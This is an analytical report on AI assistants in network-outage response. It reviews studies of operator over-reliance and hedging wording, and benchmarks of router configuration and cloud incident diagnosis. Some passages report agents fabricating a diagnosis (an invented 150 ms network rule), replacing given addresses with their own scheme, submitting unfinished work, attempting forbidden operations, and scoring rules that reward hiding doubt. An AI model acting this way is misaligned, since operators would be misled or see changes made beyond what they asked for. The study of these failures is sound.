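*Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) defines excessive reliance as accepting a system's suggestions more often than the system is right. In Kim's study, participants using an AI that expressed no uncertainty gave the same answer as the AI 80.9% of the time, although it was right only half the time. They also took 2.13 minutes per question, compared with 1.57 for people without AI.

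An engineer who knows the network should be harder to mislead than a layperson answering medical questions, but an outage leaves less time to check advice. *Offloading Score* (2026), a coding experiment that compares one-hour and four-hour limits, cites seven earlier studies as evidence that time pressure makes people rely more on outside tools. In *PaperTrail* (2026), participants used AI answers about research papers, with each claim in an answer linked to its evidence. More than half said lack of time made it harder to use these features properly. One said the short deadline made them depend on the AI more and check less.

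Links alone are a weak safeguard. Kim and colleagues recorded a click on a source for only about a third of the AI's answers, although participants said they had used the sources for around two thirds. Some had read only the titles. An operator in a hurry is more likely to read a decisive number if it is in the message, with the link beside it for anyone who doubts it.

### How wording changes reliance

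In the medical experiment, the AI hedged half of the answers it gave to two of the groups. One group saw first-person phrases such as "I'm not sure, but it seems", and the other saw impersonal ones such as "It's not clear, but it seems". The facts in the answers were the same.

| Group | Agreed with the AI | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| AI without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| AI with first-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% |
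| AI with impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% |

Only the first-person hedges had a statistically significant effect compared with the AI that never hedged. This is weaker evidence for using the first person than it seems, because the two hedging groups didn't differ significantly from each other in agreement or accuracy. Writing "I don't know" is still a sensible default because it is short and makes clear to the operator that the gap is in the assistant's knowledge, whereas "it's unclear" could mean that nobody knows.

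A language model's ordinary explanations convey little of the available information about how reliable its answers are. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments with 301 people and three language models that are now old. Participants read a model's answer and explanation, then estimated the chance that the answer was right. Given one right answer and one wrong one, the probability the model assigned to its answer was higher for the right one 75% to 78% of the time. Participants' estimates were higher for the right one only 59% to 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

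Longer explanations made people more confident without making them better at telling right answers from wrong ones. This is a good reason to keep advice short during an outage, as is the time it takes to read. When Steyvers and colleagues looked only at cases in which the wording matched the model's confidence, people estimated more accurately how likely its answers were to be right. They still didn't choose better answers to the multiple-choice questions, because most of them knew too little about the subject. An operator can respond better to a warning that the assistant is unsure if it comes with a check that can show whether the advice is right.

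The choice of phrase can make a large difference. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports how often people relied on an answer after different openings:

| Opening | Relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I'm pretty confident it's" | 84% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

The figures rise in steps of four points, which suggests only about 25 judgments per phrase, so the difference between "pretty sure" and "fairly sure" may be chance. But the jump from 4% to 52% is far too large to be chance. If an assistant is 70% confident but writes "I'm not sure, maybe it's the new filter", the operator may ignore its best guess. Stating the number avoids this problem, if the assistant's past diagnoses show that it is well calibrated.

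A message can also make people think about what the advice depends on. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) tested several kinds of prompt meant to make people think critically about AI-written plans and drafts. People missed the fewest errors with prompts about assumptions and the most with what-if prompts. The effect was small, and no other pair of groups differed significantly. The study offers modest support for stating the assumption behind a recommendation, such as "if router A has room".

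### Whether operators would ignore constant hedging

If an assistant attaches a warning to everything, operators may stop reading the warnings. None of these experiments can show whether this happens, because Kim's participants saw only eight questions in about 20 minutes, while an on-call engineer might use the same assistant for a year. Even in that short time, though, first-person hedges lowered participants' stated willingness to use the AI from 3.25 to 2.91 on a five-point scale, and one participant complained that it was "very non-committal".

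Kim and colleagues also chose at random which answers to hedge, so hedging was unrelated to whether an answer was right. This makes the experiment a fair test of indiscriminate warnings. In the first-person group, hedging raised people's accuracy from 43.6% to 52.0% when the AI was wrong, but lowered it from 92.2% to 89.2% when the AI was right. The gain outweighed the loss because the AI was wrong half the time.

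If the effects of hedging stayed the same size with a more accurate assistant, random hedging would stop helping once the assistant was right about 74% of the time, and at 90% it would make people's answers slightly worse. Impersonal hedges would stop helping at only about 57%. These estimates are imprecise, but it is clear enough that the more often an assistant is right, the more selective its warnings need to be.

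The objection is a good argument against hedging every line, but not against flagging uncertainty. A flag is useful when it marks a claim that is more doubtful than the rest of the message and that would change what the operator does if it were wrong. By that standard, an assistant doesn't need to warn that a graph might be a few seconds old, but it should say when it hasn't verified a restore command. Developers have to train a model to make this distinction reliably, since an instruction to "be cautious" may only produce more caveats.

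### A message for the ticket shop's operator

At 14:08 the ticket shop's operator has asked how to fix the failing payments. Suppose the assistant can read the payment logs but not the routers. It could reply as follows:

> **I recommend checking router A's current load and moving the payments there if it is no more than half full.** You can move them back at any time. If A is more than half full, I recommend leaving the payments where they are and listing the changes on router B since 14:00 instead. All 212 payments that failed between 14:05 and 14:08 went through B, and none went through A. I infer that the fault is in B or in the bank's link to B, and moving the payments avoids both. I can't see B's configuration, so I don't know which of the two it is. I also don't have a verified restore command for this Nokia.

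The message is about 100 words long, and the operator can start acting after the first two paragraphs. The text includes the count of failed payments, so he can see why the assistant suspects router B without opening a link. If he doubts the count, he can search the same log.

The message leaves out the assistant's 70% estimate that a recent change on B caused the outage, because the estimate doesn't affect the first step. Moving the payments to A works whatever the cause, as long as A has room, and the assistant doesn't know whether it does. Including the estimate would draw the operator's attention to a question he can leave until the payments are working.

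If A turns out to be full, the cause does matter, because a rollback can fix a bad change on B but not a fault in the bank's link. The next message should give the 70% estimate, name the link as the other possible cause and ask for the list of changes. If the list shows no recent change, the operator should call the bank instead of rolling back.

The assistant must be just as careful when a check fails. If it gains access to B but its request for B's list of changes times out, it should write, "I couldn't read B's list of changes." It must not write, "I found no recent changes on B", because the operator would reasonably take that as a reason to suspect the bank.

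Once the operator pastes in the list and it shows the new filter at 14:02, with no line allowing other traffic, the assistant can drop its 70% estimate and call the filter the likely cause. It should keep only its flag about the restore command, until someone has looked the command up.

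## Tests of vendor-specific commands and configurations

When the ticket shop's outage ended, the assistant still had no verified command for restoring the Nokia router's earlier configuration. Such gaps are common because each vendor has its own commands for the same job and a language model can write a plausible one for any of them. Between April and August 2026, three research groups published tests of how often model-written commands and configurations do what the operator asked.

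### Why models guess at vendor commands

Many vendors' commands look alike. Arista's closely resemble Cisco's, for example, so a model that has learned one system well can write plausible commands for another it has barely learned. Developers also tend to train models in ways that reward guessing over answering "I don't know".

Commands change between versions too. Cisco added the keyword `exclude-ipv4` to one of its tunnel commands in release 25.4.1 of IOS XR. Routers on older releases don't support it, and models with an earlier training cutoff have no data on it. Checking the manual doesn't always give a clear answer. Cisco's manual gives the range for the number that identifies a link's color as 0 to 31 in one sentence and 0 to 255 in the next, apparently because somebody added the new limit without removing the old one.

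Models' training data also contains few real configurations. *Benchmarking LLM-Driven Network Configuration Repair* (Protogeros, Asadli and colleagues, 2026) had to use generated configurations because companies keep their real ones private. Some vendors show their full manuals only to customers, so models have to learn from tutorials and forum posts instead.

When a router rejects a command, as ShowNet's devices did about one time in seven, the operator at least sees an error message. No such warning appears if the router accepts a command that doesn't do what the operator intended.

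### The same words on Juniper and Cisco routers

Large networks send some of their traffic through tunnels, which are paths that a router sets up across chosen links. Operators label the links with "colors" and configure each tunnel to use or avoid certain colors. Suppose that during an outage, an operator wants to keep a tunnel off the red links, which run through a damaged cable duct, and the blue links, which are nearly full.

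The obvious command names both colors after the word "exclude". Its meaning depends on the maker, according to Juniper's *Specifying Tunnel Constraints (Affinity/Mask or Include/Exclude)* and Cisco's reference for one family of IOS XR routers:

| Instruction | Juniper | Cisco IOS XR |
|---|---|---|
| Exclude red and blue, in one list | Avoids links with either color | Avoids only links with both colors |
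| Include red and blue, in one list | `include-any` accepts either color, `include-all` requires both | Requires both colors |

An assistant that translates the Juniper instruction word for word will write `affinity exclude red blue`. The Cisco router accepts this, but the tunnel can still run through the damaged duct on any link that is red but not blue. To exclude links of either color, as the Juniper instruction does, the operator has to enter each color on its own line.

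Working engineers find this confusing too. On a mailing list for Juniper users, one asked whether excluding gold and silver rules out links with either color or only links with both. In *MPLS admin groups implementation*, Vitkovsky replied that it means either, and that several values of the same kind always mean "or". That rule is right for `exclude` but wrong for `include-all`, which requires every color in the list, according to Juniper's *include-all (for Administrative Groups)*.

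Cisco's older IOS system uses numbers instead of color names. Each link has 32 bits, one per color. The tunnel has a mask, which selects the bits to check, and an affinity, which gives the values those bits must have. Cisco's rule is that a tunnel may use a link if

affinity = link attributes AND mask,

where AND keeps only the bits that are 1 in both numbers.

Lin, Zhou and Yu (2025), in *An LLM-based Agentic Framework for Accessible Network Control*, use the difference between Juniper and Cisco configurations to show why language models struggle with several vendors at once. Their Juniper configuration numbers red as 15 and blue as 8, then includes red and excludes blue. For the same goal on Cisco, they give `affinity 0x08 mask 0x0A`. The mask checks bits 1 and 3, and the affinity requires bit 3 to be on and bit 1 to be off, so the command is correct only if red is numbered 3 and blue is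 numbered 1.

Juniper's *Configuring Administrative Groups* requires names and values to be identical on every router in a domain. If the Juniper and Cisco routers share a network, the Cisco command needs affinity 0x8000 and mask 0x8100, which checks bits 15 and 8. With the published numbers, the tunnel would reject a link that is only red, which it is supposed to use. Lin and colleagues may have had two separate networks in mind, but a model that learned the Juniper and Cisco versions as translations of each other would produce a valid command that leaves the tunnel without a path.

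By default, a Juniper path that lists no colors can also use any link, while a Cisco tunnel with no affinity setting requires the first 16 bits to be off and so avoids every link with one of those colors. Coloring a link can therefore make it unusable for a Cisco tunnel that nobody has edited. On IOS XR, the router then takes the tunnel down if it can't find another path within five minutes. A rollback timer shorter than that would expire before the operator saw the damage.

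### Configuring emulated routers

*NetConfArena* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2026), the largest of the three tests, had AI agents configure small networks of emulated routers, which run the vendor's real software on an ordinary computer. The researchers turned manuals, tutorials and practice exercises into 96 task templates and made five versions of each with different addresses and names. Four models attempted all 480 tasks both with and without a "thinking" mode, in which the model reasons at length before acting, making 3,840 runs.

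An agent had 20 turns, and in each it could read the running configurations, apply commands, run read-only checks, wait, or submit the work as finished. Hidden tests then checked the network's behavior, such as which path a router had chosen, and a run succeeded only if it passed every test.

The pass rates come from Liu and colleagues, while the third column follows from their counts of correct and incorrect submissions.

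| Model | Passed | Correct when it submitted | Actions that produced an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 85.2% | 96% | 2.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, thinking | 73.8% | 80% | 1.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 65.6% | 77% | 2.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, thinking | 79.4% | 90% | 3.8% |
| Qwen3 32B | 23.3% | 29% | 9.0% |
| Qwen3 32B, thinking | 42.1% | 48% | 13.9% |
| Qwen3 8B | 4.6% | 28% | 45.5% |
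| Qwen3 8B, thinking | 9.4% | 17% | 31.7% |

The third column matters as much to an operator as the second, because submitting amounts to reporting that the job is done. The best agent was right about 96% of the time when it submitted. In about three quarters of its failures, it used up its 20 turns without submitting. That is less dangerous than a false report of success because the operator knows the work is unfinished, but the half-made changes are still on the routers. The small Qwen model, which could run on a company's own computers during a network outage, was usually wrong when it submitted.

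Checks made up 52% to 59% of the DeepSeek agents' actions, whereas the small Qwen model used far more of its turns to change the configuration. This doesn't prove that checking caused DeepSeek's better results, since the DeepSeek models have also learned more commands. But one successful run shows how checking can help an agent correct a mistake. The agent had to steer three groups of addresses across four routers. It attached a penalty to one router port to discourage traffic from using that route, then attached another to the same port. The router accepted the second penalty and dropped the first without warning. The agent found that one route hadn't moved, reread the running configuration, and restored the missing penalty. It passed every test after 19 turns.

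Liu and colleagues sort the failures into four kinds but don't report how common each is.

| Kind of failure | Example |
|---|---|
| Missing knowledge | The agent didn't use the command for summarizing routes in one protocol and imitated a method from another |
| Unproductive hesitation | The agent repeated the same checks until it had too few turns left to finish |
| Giving up early | After one badly formatted action, the agent submitted without configuring anything |
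| Departing from the request | The agent replaced the addresses it was given with a scheme of its own |

The first kind of failure is closest to bluffing. The commands in the borrowed method were valid, but they also disturbed settings that the task required. Departures from the request are harder to spot in an outage, because the new configuration is internally consistent and an operator in a hurry may not compare every address. An assistant trained only to be cautious would be likely to fail by hesitating. Giving up early explains much of why thinking made the best model worse. In 7.9% of its runs, DeepSeek V4 Pro submitted without trying to configure anything, often after attempting several actions in one turn, which the rules didn't allow.

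The tests check for unwanted side effects only where the task explicitly forbids them, so a repair could pass and still break something else. The networks are small, each uses equipment from only one vendor, and no task involves a rollback.

### Repairing a broken network in one attempt

Protogeros and colleagues built their benchmark, Cornetto, to measure side effects. It contains 231 broken networks of 20 to 754 routers, laid out like real ones. The researchers generated a working configuration for each network, then planted one to eight faults of 27 possible kinds, such as a wrong subnet mask or a filter that blocks everything. On average, the faults changed about 50 of a network's roughly 16,000 lines of configuration.

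To judge a repair, Cornetto uses Batfish to calculate how every router would forward traffic and compares the result with the working network. It checks four kinds of property: that traffic from a router can reach a destination, that it can't, that it always passes through a particular router on the way, and that it spreads over a certain number of paths. Let *F* be the number of violated properties that the repair restores, *U* the number it leaves violated and *R* the number of healthy properties it breaks. Then

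fix score = *F* / (*F* + *U* + *R*),

regression rate = *R* / (*F* + *U* + *R*).

If a fault violates ten properties and a repair restores eight of them but breaks two others, the fix score is 8/12, or 67%, and the regression rate is 2/12, or 17%. The denominator is the total number of violations, old and new, so a regression rate of 8.6% doesn't mean that the repair broke 8.6% of the healthy network. A repair fully solves a network only if it restores every violated property and breaks no others.

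The table shows the seven strongest of the nine models. The last column is the average regression rate divided by the average fix score, so it is approximate.

| Model | Fix score | Regression rate | Fully solved | Properties broken per 100 restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 57.8% | 8.6% | 25.5% | 15 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 44.2% | 3.5% | 24.3% | 8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 55.4% | 11.3% | 24.2% | 20 |
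| GPT-5.1 | 45.4% | 5.3% | 22.9% | 12 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 47.2% | 13.9% | 18.6% | 29 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 37.2% | 5.4% | 17.3% | 15 |
| GPT-5 mini | 33.9% | 12.8% | 16.9% | 38 |

GPT-5.2 fully solved only about three more networks than Claude 4.5 Opus, which could be chance, but it broke about twice as many properties for each property it restored. During an outage, GPT-5.2's higher fix score matters more if the whole network is down, because a repair has little left to break, but the operator has more to lose from a regression if half of the payments are failing and everything else works.

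For these scores, each model received the network's layout, the broken configurations and a list of the violated properties, and had to answer in one attempt. It couldn't query a router, run Batfish or see whether its repair worked, and it got a second try only if the grading program couldn't read its answer. STRATUS repaired far more faults once it could retry and undo, so an agent with the same tools would probably do much better here too. But Cornetto is easier than a real outage in one way, because it gives the model a complete list of what is broken, which no operator has.

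The models tended to stop after finding some of the faults in a network that had several. They were more likely to miss a fault, or to report faults that didn't exist, when the network had only one. Protogeros and colleagues suspect that a single fault leaves too few clues. If they are right, an assistant is most likely to invent a diagnosis when it has little evidence, which is also when the operator is least able to correct it.

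### One request, three makers

Menezes, Bitzki and colleagues (2026), in *A Reproducible Semantic Benchmark for Multivendor DSM-to-CLI Translation*, directly tested how the vendor affects whether models write correct commands. They gave five models structured descriptions of desired setups and asked for the commands to create them on Cisco, Arista and Huawei devices. Each model attempted each of five simple tasks, such as assigning an address, ten times per vendor, for 750 runs in total. The commands were correct in 93.6% of the runs for Cisco, 92.4% for Arista and 76.0% for Huawei.

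The gap between Huawei and the other two vendors is smaller than the headline figures suggest. A provider's outage stopped 50 of Claude Opus 4.6's runs, and a fault in one of the judging models spoiled 17 others, nearly all of them for Huawei. Without those runs, the success rates are 100% for Cisco, 99.6% for Arista and about 88% for Huawei. Most of the remaining Huawei failures came from DeepSeek, which was perfect on Cisco and Arista. The other four models together were right in 169 of 175 Huawei runs, or 97%.

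An assistant's performance on one maker's equipment is therefore poor evidence of its performance on another's, so a company with Huawei routers should test its assistant on them. Averaging the results across all three makers would have obscured DeepSeek's weakness.

Of the 12 answers with a real error in meaning, 11 left out something the description required, much like the ticket shop's filter with its missing line. Operators can easily overlook such errors because there is no wrong line to notice.

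Three other language models judged these commands by majority vote, and nobody ran them on a device. The judges disagreed far more often about Huawei than about Cisco. They too may be less accurate on Huawei's commands, so they could have missed some errors. The tasks also left out routing policies and filters, where a mistake does more damage.

The three benchmarks tested no models released after spring 2026, so today's best assistants would probably score higher. They are especially likely to make fewer spelling mistakes, since the best agent in NetConfArena already produced an error in only 2% of its actions. This makes it more important to check what commands mean, because operators who rarely see a command rejected will be less likely to doubt the ones the router accepts.

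### How to verify a command

Nobody has tested the following procedure as a whole, but there is some evidence for most of its steps.

1. Identify the maker, operating system and version. `show version` does this on Cisco and Juniper routers, while on Huawei's the command is `display version`. No experiment isolates this step, but it could have stopped ShowNet's chatbot from writing IOS XE commands for an IOS XR router.
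2. Read the running configuration. In Cornetto, models almost always did better with the whole network's configuration than with only the faulty files, because the healthy routers show how the faulty ones should fit in. Reading it also gives the assistant the real addresses and names, so it has less reason to invent its own.
3. Use the device's own help. On most routers, typing `?` after part of a command lists the words that the installed version accepts next. None of the three benchmarks measured the benefit. The help confirms spelling but usually not meaning. It can show that a color may follow `exclude`, but not whether two colors mean either or both.
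4. Retrieve the manual for that version. In preliminary experiments with the older GPT-4o, Lin and colleagues found that the quality of a configuration depended heavily on whether their system had retrieved the right material. Cornetto offers indirect evidence from models that chose which configuration files to read. GPT-5 mini picked out 83% of the faulty routers and its fix score rose by 5.7 points. Gemini 3 Flash found only 68% of them and its score fell by 4.7 points.
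5. Validate the change before applying it, ideally with a program such as Batfish, and test the network's behavior afterward. Protogeros and colleagues conclude from the regressions that a verifier should prove a repair safe before anyone deploys it, although they haven't yet tested a model working with one.
6. If a step is impossible, say what is unknown and who or what could settle it. That might be a page of the manual, a spare router, the maker's support line or the colleague who wrote the configuration.

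None of the benchmarks rewards a model for admitting ignorance. In NetConfArena, an agent that stops to ask for the manual fails the task just like one that bluffs. In Cornetto, a model that declines to answer gets a fix score of zero, and its only advantage is that it causes no regressions. Developers therefore can't tell from these scores alone whether a model will admit that it doesn't know.

During an outage, an assistant with read-only access can finish the first three steps of the procedure in seconds, and one with a stored copy of the manuals can do the fourth almost as fast. If the operator has to type everything, the assistant should ask for the version first and use the remaining steps only for commands that change something. The operator can often restore service without the unfamiliar command, for example by moving the payments to router A.

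### When a labeled guess is still useful

An assistant that named only commands it had verified would also slow the operator down. An operator who has never used a Huawei router is better off with "I think it's `display version`" than with advice to consult the manual. If the guess is wrong, the router will most likely reject it, and the operator will have lost a few seconds. A guess can also give them the right term to look up.

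A guess about a change can be worth giving too, if the operator can test the result and undo it. Asked how to keep a Cisco tunnel off red and blue links, an assistant without the manual could reply:

> `affinity exclude red` and `affinity exclude blue` should go on separate lines. I believe putting both colors on one line excludes only links that have both, but I haven't checked this for your release. Afterward, `show mpls traffic-eng tunnels` should list two constraints and show that the tunnel has found a path.

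The operator can act on this immediately and knows which part is uncertain. The suggested check would catch the most likely mistake, entering both colors on one line out of habit.

Labeling a command as a guess would not justify suggesting it if it could delete data, restart a router or change a filter that the rest of the network depends on. An operator who reads "I think this only clears the temporary files" has reason to doubt the command but no safe way to test it, because testing it means running it. The assistant should withhold the command and tell the operator which page of the manual to check.

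## Tests of diagnosis and repair in simulated cloud outages

An assistant can write a valid command for a machine that isn't broken, so researchers test whether AI agents can locate a fault as well as fix it. They break a working copy of a cloud service and let an agent try to repair it. Almost all of these tests run on Kubernetes, which accepts the same commands whoever owns the machines, so they reveal little about vendor-specific configuration. They do show how agents investigate and how their repairs affect the rest of the system.

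### How researchers stage an outage

A live test usually runs as follows:

1. The researchers start a demonstration application, such as an online shop or a train-ticket site. It consists of roughly 10 to 40 services, small programs that each do one job and call one another over the network.
2. A traffic generator sends the application requests, as customers would.
3. Another program plants a fault, for example by changing the port on which one service expects its requests.
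4. The agent receives tools for reading metrics, logs and traces (records of a single request's path through the services) and for changing the system.
5. When the agent finishes or runs out of time, a program checks whether the application has recovered.

Other researchers save the alerts, logs and metrics of a failure as a snapshot and give every agent the same files. Snapshots take few resources to use and make the evidence identical for every agent, but the agent can't run a new check on the system, try a repair or do any damage. Clark, Su and colleagues (2026) argue in *SREGym* that a snapshot reduces troubleshooting to sorting through logs. A snapshot also removes the time limit on collecting evidence. In Pinto's database incidents, the lock that mattered might be gone before anyone could look for it, whereas a recording stays the same however long the agent takes. Some tests fall in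 between, such as ORCA-bench. Tian and colleagues group it with tests that present a fixed incident through mocked tools or a recorded period.

The choice of fault matters as much as the choice between live and recorded outages. Some researchers use tools that only create symptoms, such as dropped network traffic. The only fix is then to switch off the tool, which no operator will find in a real outage. Easy faults can also inflate scores. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Microservice RCA with a Fault Propagation-Aware Benchmark* (2025) warns that oversimplified tests may lead researchers to overestimate diagnosis methods. Its harder collection contains 1,430 validated failures from 9,152 planted faults.

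### SREGym

SREGym is a live test with 90 problems. The agent first submits a written diagnosis and later reports that it has finished the repair. A language model grades the diagnosis using nine yes-or-no questions about where the fault is, what it is and what it affects. The diagnosis passes if at least seven answers are yes. On a sample of 100 diagnoses, the model's judgments matched a human expert's 95% of the time. To grade the repair, a program checks whether the fault is gone and the system is healthy.

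Clark and colleagues ran each agent on every problem three times in a quiet system and three times with "noise", meaning brief disturbances unrelated to the fault, such as a program that crashes and recovers by itself. A new pair of disturbances began every five minutes and lasted two minutes.

| Agent and model | Diagnosed, quiet | Diagnosed, noisy | Mitigated, quiet | Mitigated, noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
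| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 72.6% | 62.6% | 75.6% | 76.3% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 70.0% | 59.3% | 63.7% | 61.9% |
| STRATUS, Sonnet 4.6 | 61.5% | 51.5% | 78.5% | 61.1% |
| STRATUS, Kimi K2.5 | 40.4% | 38.1% | 40.4% | 41.9% |

These figures are from November. In the May version of the paper, Clark and colleagues gave the lowest mitigation rate as 57.3% instead of 40.4%. The models date from early 2026, so the strongest current ones would probably score higher.

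Clark and colleagues credit STRATUS's high mitigation rate in the quiet system to its ability to undo a failed repair and try again. The comparison with Claude Code, which ran on the same model, supports this only weakly. STRATUS was ahead by about 8 runs in 270, which could be chance, and with noise it fell 15 points behind, often because it ran out of time. Undo made a much larger difference in earlier tests of STRATUS with GPT-4o, but SREGym did not test STRATUS without undo.

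The agents also struggled more with unfamiliar kinds of failure than the averages show. On 34 problems from older benchmarks, Claude Code both diagnosed and fixed the fault in 60.8% of quiet runs. On 13 problems with new kinds of failure, such as disk errors and self-sustaining overloads, it did so in 28.2%. Codex's rate fell from 57.8% to 15.4%.

### How agents fix faults they have misdiagnosed

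An agent can repair faults more often than it identifies them because some repairs succeed despite a wrong diagnosis. Clark and colleagues report that STRATUS with Sonnet 4.6, in the quiet system, fixed the problem 89.2% of the time when its diagnosis was right and 61.5% of the time when it was wrong. Its diagnosis was wrong in 38.5% of runs, so about 24% of all runs (0.385 × 0.615) ended in a repair after a wrong diagnosis. These runs made up almost a third of its successes.

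This is partly because the agent has to submit its diagnosis before it starts the repair, so what it learns from a failed repair can't raise its diagnosis score. STRATUS made an average of 3.8 repair attempts after a wrong diagnosis, compared with 1.9 after a right one.

A diagnosis can also fail the grading and still be good enough for a repair. Three of the nine questions concern the mechanism of the fault, so a diagnosis that names the right service and its effects but gets those three wrong scores six and fails. An operator who knew only which service had failed could often roll it back successfully. In other runs, the agents recognized a symptom and applied a remedy that usually works for it, without understanding the cause.

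This supports mitigating with a reversible action before the cause is certain. It doesn't support acting on just any guess, since a wrong diagnosis lowered the chance of a successful repair by 25 to 46 percentage points, depending on the agent and the noise. Even agents with a correct diagnosis failed to fix the problem in 11% to 32% of runs.

### Many checks, one hypothesis

On average, the agents in SREGym ran between 19 and 28 read-only commands before making their first change. However, the number of checks mattered less than what the agents checked.

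In one problem, the shop's frontend, the service that customers' browsers talk to, had lost the setting that held the shopping cart's address. Clark and colleagues describe two attempts to repair it. STRATUS listed the running programs, noticed that the product catalog had a suspiciously low memory limit and raised the limit, which did not fix the cart. Codex started with the failing requests, traced them to the frontend, saw that the cart's address was missing and restored it.

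Clark and colleagues found that all the agents took the first plausible anomaly to be the cause and interpreted later evidence to fit. In another problem, a database had an invalid password. Agents often blamed a memory shortage, although they had seen that the network connection to the database succeeded and only the login failed. One agent considered the password several times and still concluded that memory was the cause.

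In nine runs with a failing disk, no agent identified the disk as the fault or suggested reading the system's disk diagnostics. The agents blamed the application's poor error handling instead.

One run also contains a clear case of bluffing. A service was slow because a setting made it clean up its memory far too often. The agent saw an unexplained gap of about 300 milliseconds in the traces and reported that a network rule was delaying traffic by 150 milliseconds in each direction. No such rule existed, and the agent never inspected the memory setting. It could have correctly reported, "Something adds 300 milliseconds between these two services, and I haven't found out what," which would have told an operator where to look next.

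### ITBench-AA

ITBench-AA tests diagnosis alone, with 59 recorded incidents. The agent searches the files and submits a list of the components that caused the failure. Artificial Analysis and IBM's *ITBench-AA* (2026) gives the scoring rule. An answer that misses any true cause scores zero. An answer that includes all of them scores

number of true causes / number of components listed.

An agent that names the one true cause scores 100%, and one that names it along with an innocent component scores 50%.

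When the test appeared in May, the best model, Claude Opus 4.7, scored 47%, ahead of GPT-5.5 at 46%. By late November, Artificial Analysis' *ITBench-AA Benchmark* ranked GPT-5.6 Sol first at 56.2%, followed by Step 5 Preview at 55.6% and Gemini 3.8 Flash at 52.5%. GPT-6 Astra, which is newer than GPT-5.6 Sol, took the fewest turns, about 13 per incident, but did not reach the top three. The best score has risen 9 points in six months, slower than progress on many other benchmarks.

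Models that investigated longer did not give better answers. In May, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview took 83 turns per incident and scored 30%, while GPT-5.5 took 31 turns and scored 46%. Artificial Analysis and IBM found that models that investigated too much tended to add other symptoms to their lists of causes, or the tool that the researchers had used to plant the fault. Blaming that tool is a mistake only possible in a staged outage, but listing symptoms as causes would matter in a real one, because an operator could waste time on a healthy service or restart it.

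The scoring rule also discourages an agent from mentioning its doubts. Suppose it believes, correctly, that there is a 70% chance that the ticket shop's new filter is the only cause and a 30% chance that the bank's link is. If it names only the filter, its expected score is 70%. If it names both, it is certain to include the true cause but scores only 50%. Whenever an incident has a single cause, naming only the most likely suspect gives the best expected score, however low its probability. The score measures how often an agent's final list is right, but an agent could raise it by leaving out the other suspects and the odds, which an operator needs.

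### Right answers without evidence

An agent can also name the right component for bad reasons. OpenRCA 2.0, another test on recorded data, labels each step by which a fault spread, so graders can compare the agent's reasoning with what happened. According to *DataTrace* (2026), which applies a similar idea to faulty data, a large share of the correct answers in OpenRCA 2.0 were not properly grounded in the evidence. *DataTrace* also cites a study of coding agents in which 0.5% to 23.2% of successful repairs, depending on the model, came from a chaotic or unverified process.

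A diagnosis that is correct by luck does no harm in a benchmark, but during an outage the operator has to decide whether to believe it. If the only evidence offered is an irrelevant log line, they have no good reason to. Operators who learn to trust such diagnoses will have no protection when one is wrong.

A diagnosis may also fail because the evidence is missing. *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?* (2026) separates these failures from reasoning errors by giving a second agent the true answer and having it try to build a path to that answer from the recorded data. The failure counts as a reasoning error if the data contained the necessary signal, and as ambiguous data if no available source did. In the ambiguous cases, the best possible diagnosis is that the records can't show the cause, but a test that grades only the final answer marks this diagnosis wrong.

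### SRE-Marathon

In most tests an agent gets one fault and a clear instruction to fix it. Tian and colleagues designed SRE-Marathon to resemble a very bad shift. Their program plants about sixty faults in an hour, four times as often at the end as at the beginning, and then adds none for half an hour. About six faults are active at a time, with a peak of up to eleven. The mix of causes follows the Microsoft Teams incidents. Many of the faults are code changes that passed the usual automatic tests, so an agent can roll them back or correct them.

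Nobody tells the agent when a fault begins. Every two minutes it receives a list of all alerts so far and its own notes, and has 110 seconds to work. It can read data, file reports, restart or roll back services, change settings and patch code. Each fault disappears by itself after four to twelve minutes, and a repair counts only if it comes before then.

The score follows each fault through three stages. Let *a* be 1 if the agent grouped at least one of the fault's alerts into an incident of its own, *b* be 1 if it named the right service and the exact item at fault, and *c* be 1 if it repaired the fault in time. Each is 0 otherwise. Let *N* be the number of faults, and let *d* be 1 if the agent ever attempted a forbidden operation, such as reading protected passwords. Then

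score = 100 × (1 − *d*/2) × (1/*N*) × the sum over all faults of (*a* + *ab* + *abc*)/3.

In an example with four faults, the agent groups the alerts from the first fault, locates the fault and repairs it, which earns 1 point. It groups the alerts from the second but blames the wrong setting, which earns 1/3. It misses the other two. The score is 100 × (1 + 1/3)/4 = 33.3, or 16.7 if the agent also attempted a forbidden operation. An agent that grouped the alerts from all four faults but located and repaired none would leave customers no better off, yet it would also score 33.3.

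Tian and colleagues tested ten methods, nine of them with two language models each. The table shows about half of the results. "Risk" is the share of actions that broke a rule or fell outside the area the fault could affect. "Harm" is the number of failed or slow customer requests as a percentage of the number in a run with no action, so a figure above 100% is worse than doing nothing.

| Method and model | Located | Repaired | Risk | Harm | Score |
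|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep-agent, Kimi K2.5 | 49.1% | 1.7% | 1.4% | 92.1% | 41.3 |
| Runbook, no model | 36.4% | 2.4% | 2.8% | 111.0% | 33.5 |
| Keep-agent, GPT-5.6 Luna | 31.3% | 1.7% | 0% | 84.5% | 31.3 |
| ORBIT, Kimi K2.5 | 0% | 0% | no actions | 92.8% | 25.6 |
| ReAct, Kimi K2.5 | 7.9% | 0.6% | 21.7% | 86.9% | 25.4 |
| RAG, Kimi K2.5 | 39.8% | 0% | 1.5% | 150.5% | 23.5 |
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Luna | 13.8% | 2.3% | 10.4% | 85.6% | 20.4 |
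| ReAct, GPT-5.6 Luna | 12.5% | 0% | 34.9% | 100.8% | 16.3 |
| Claude Code, GPT-5.6 Luna | 7.0% | 0% | 0% | 80.7% | 14.3 |
| Codex, Kimi K2.5 | 3.9% | 1.1% | 17.1% | 131.7% | 8.1 |

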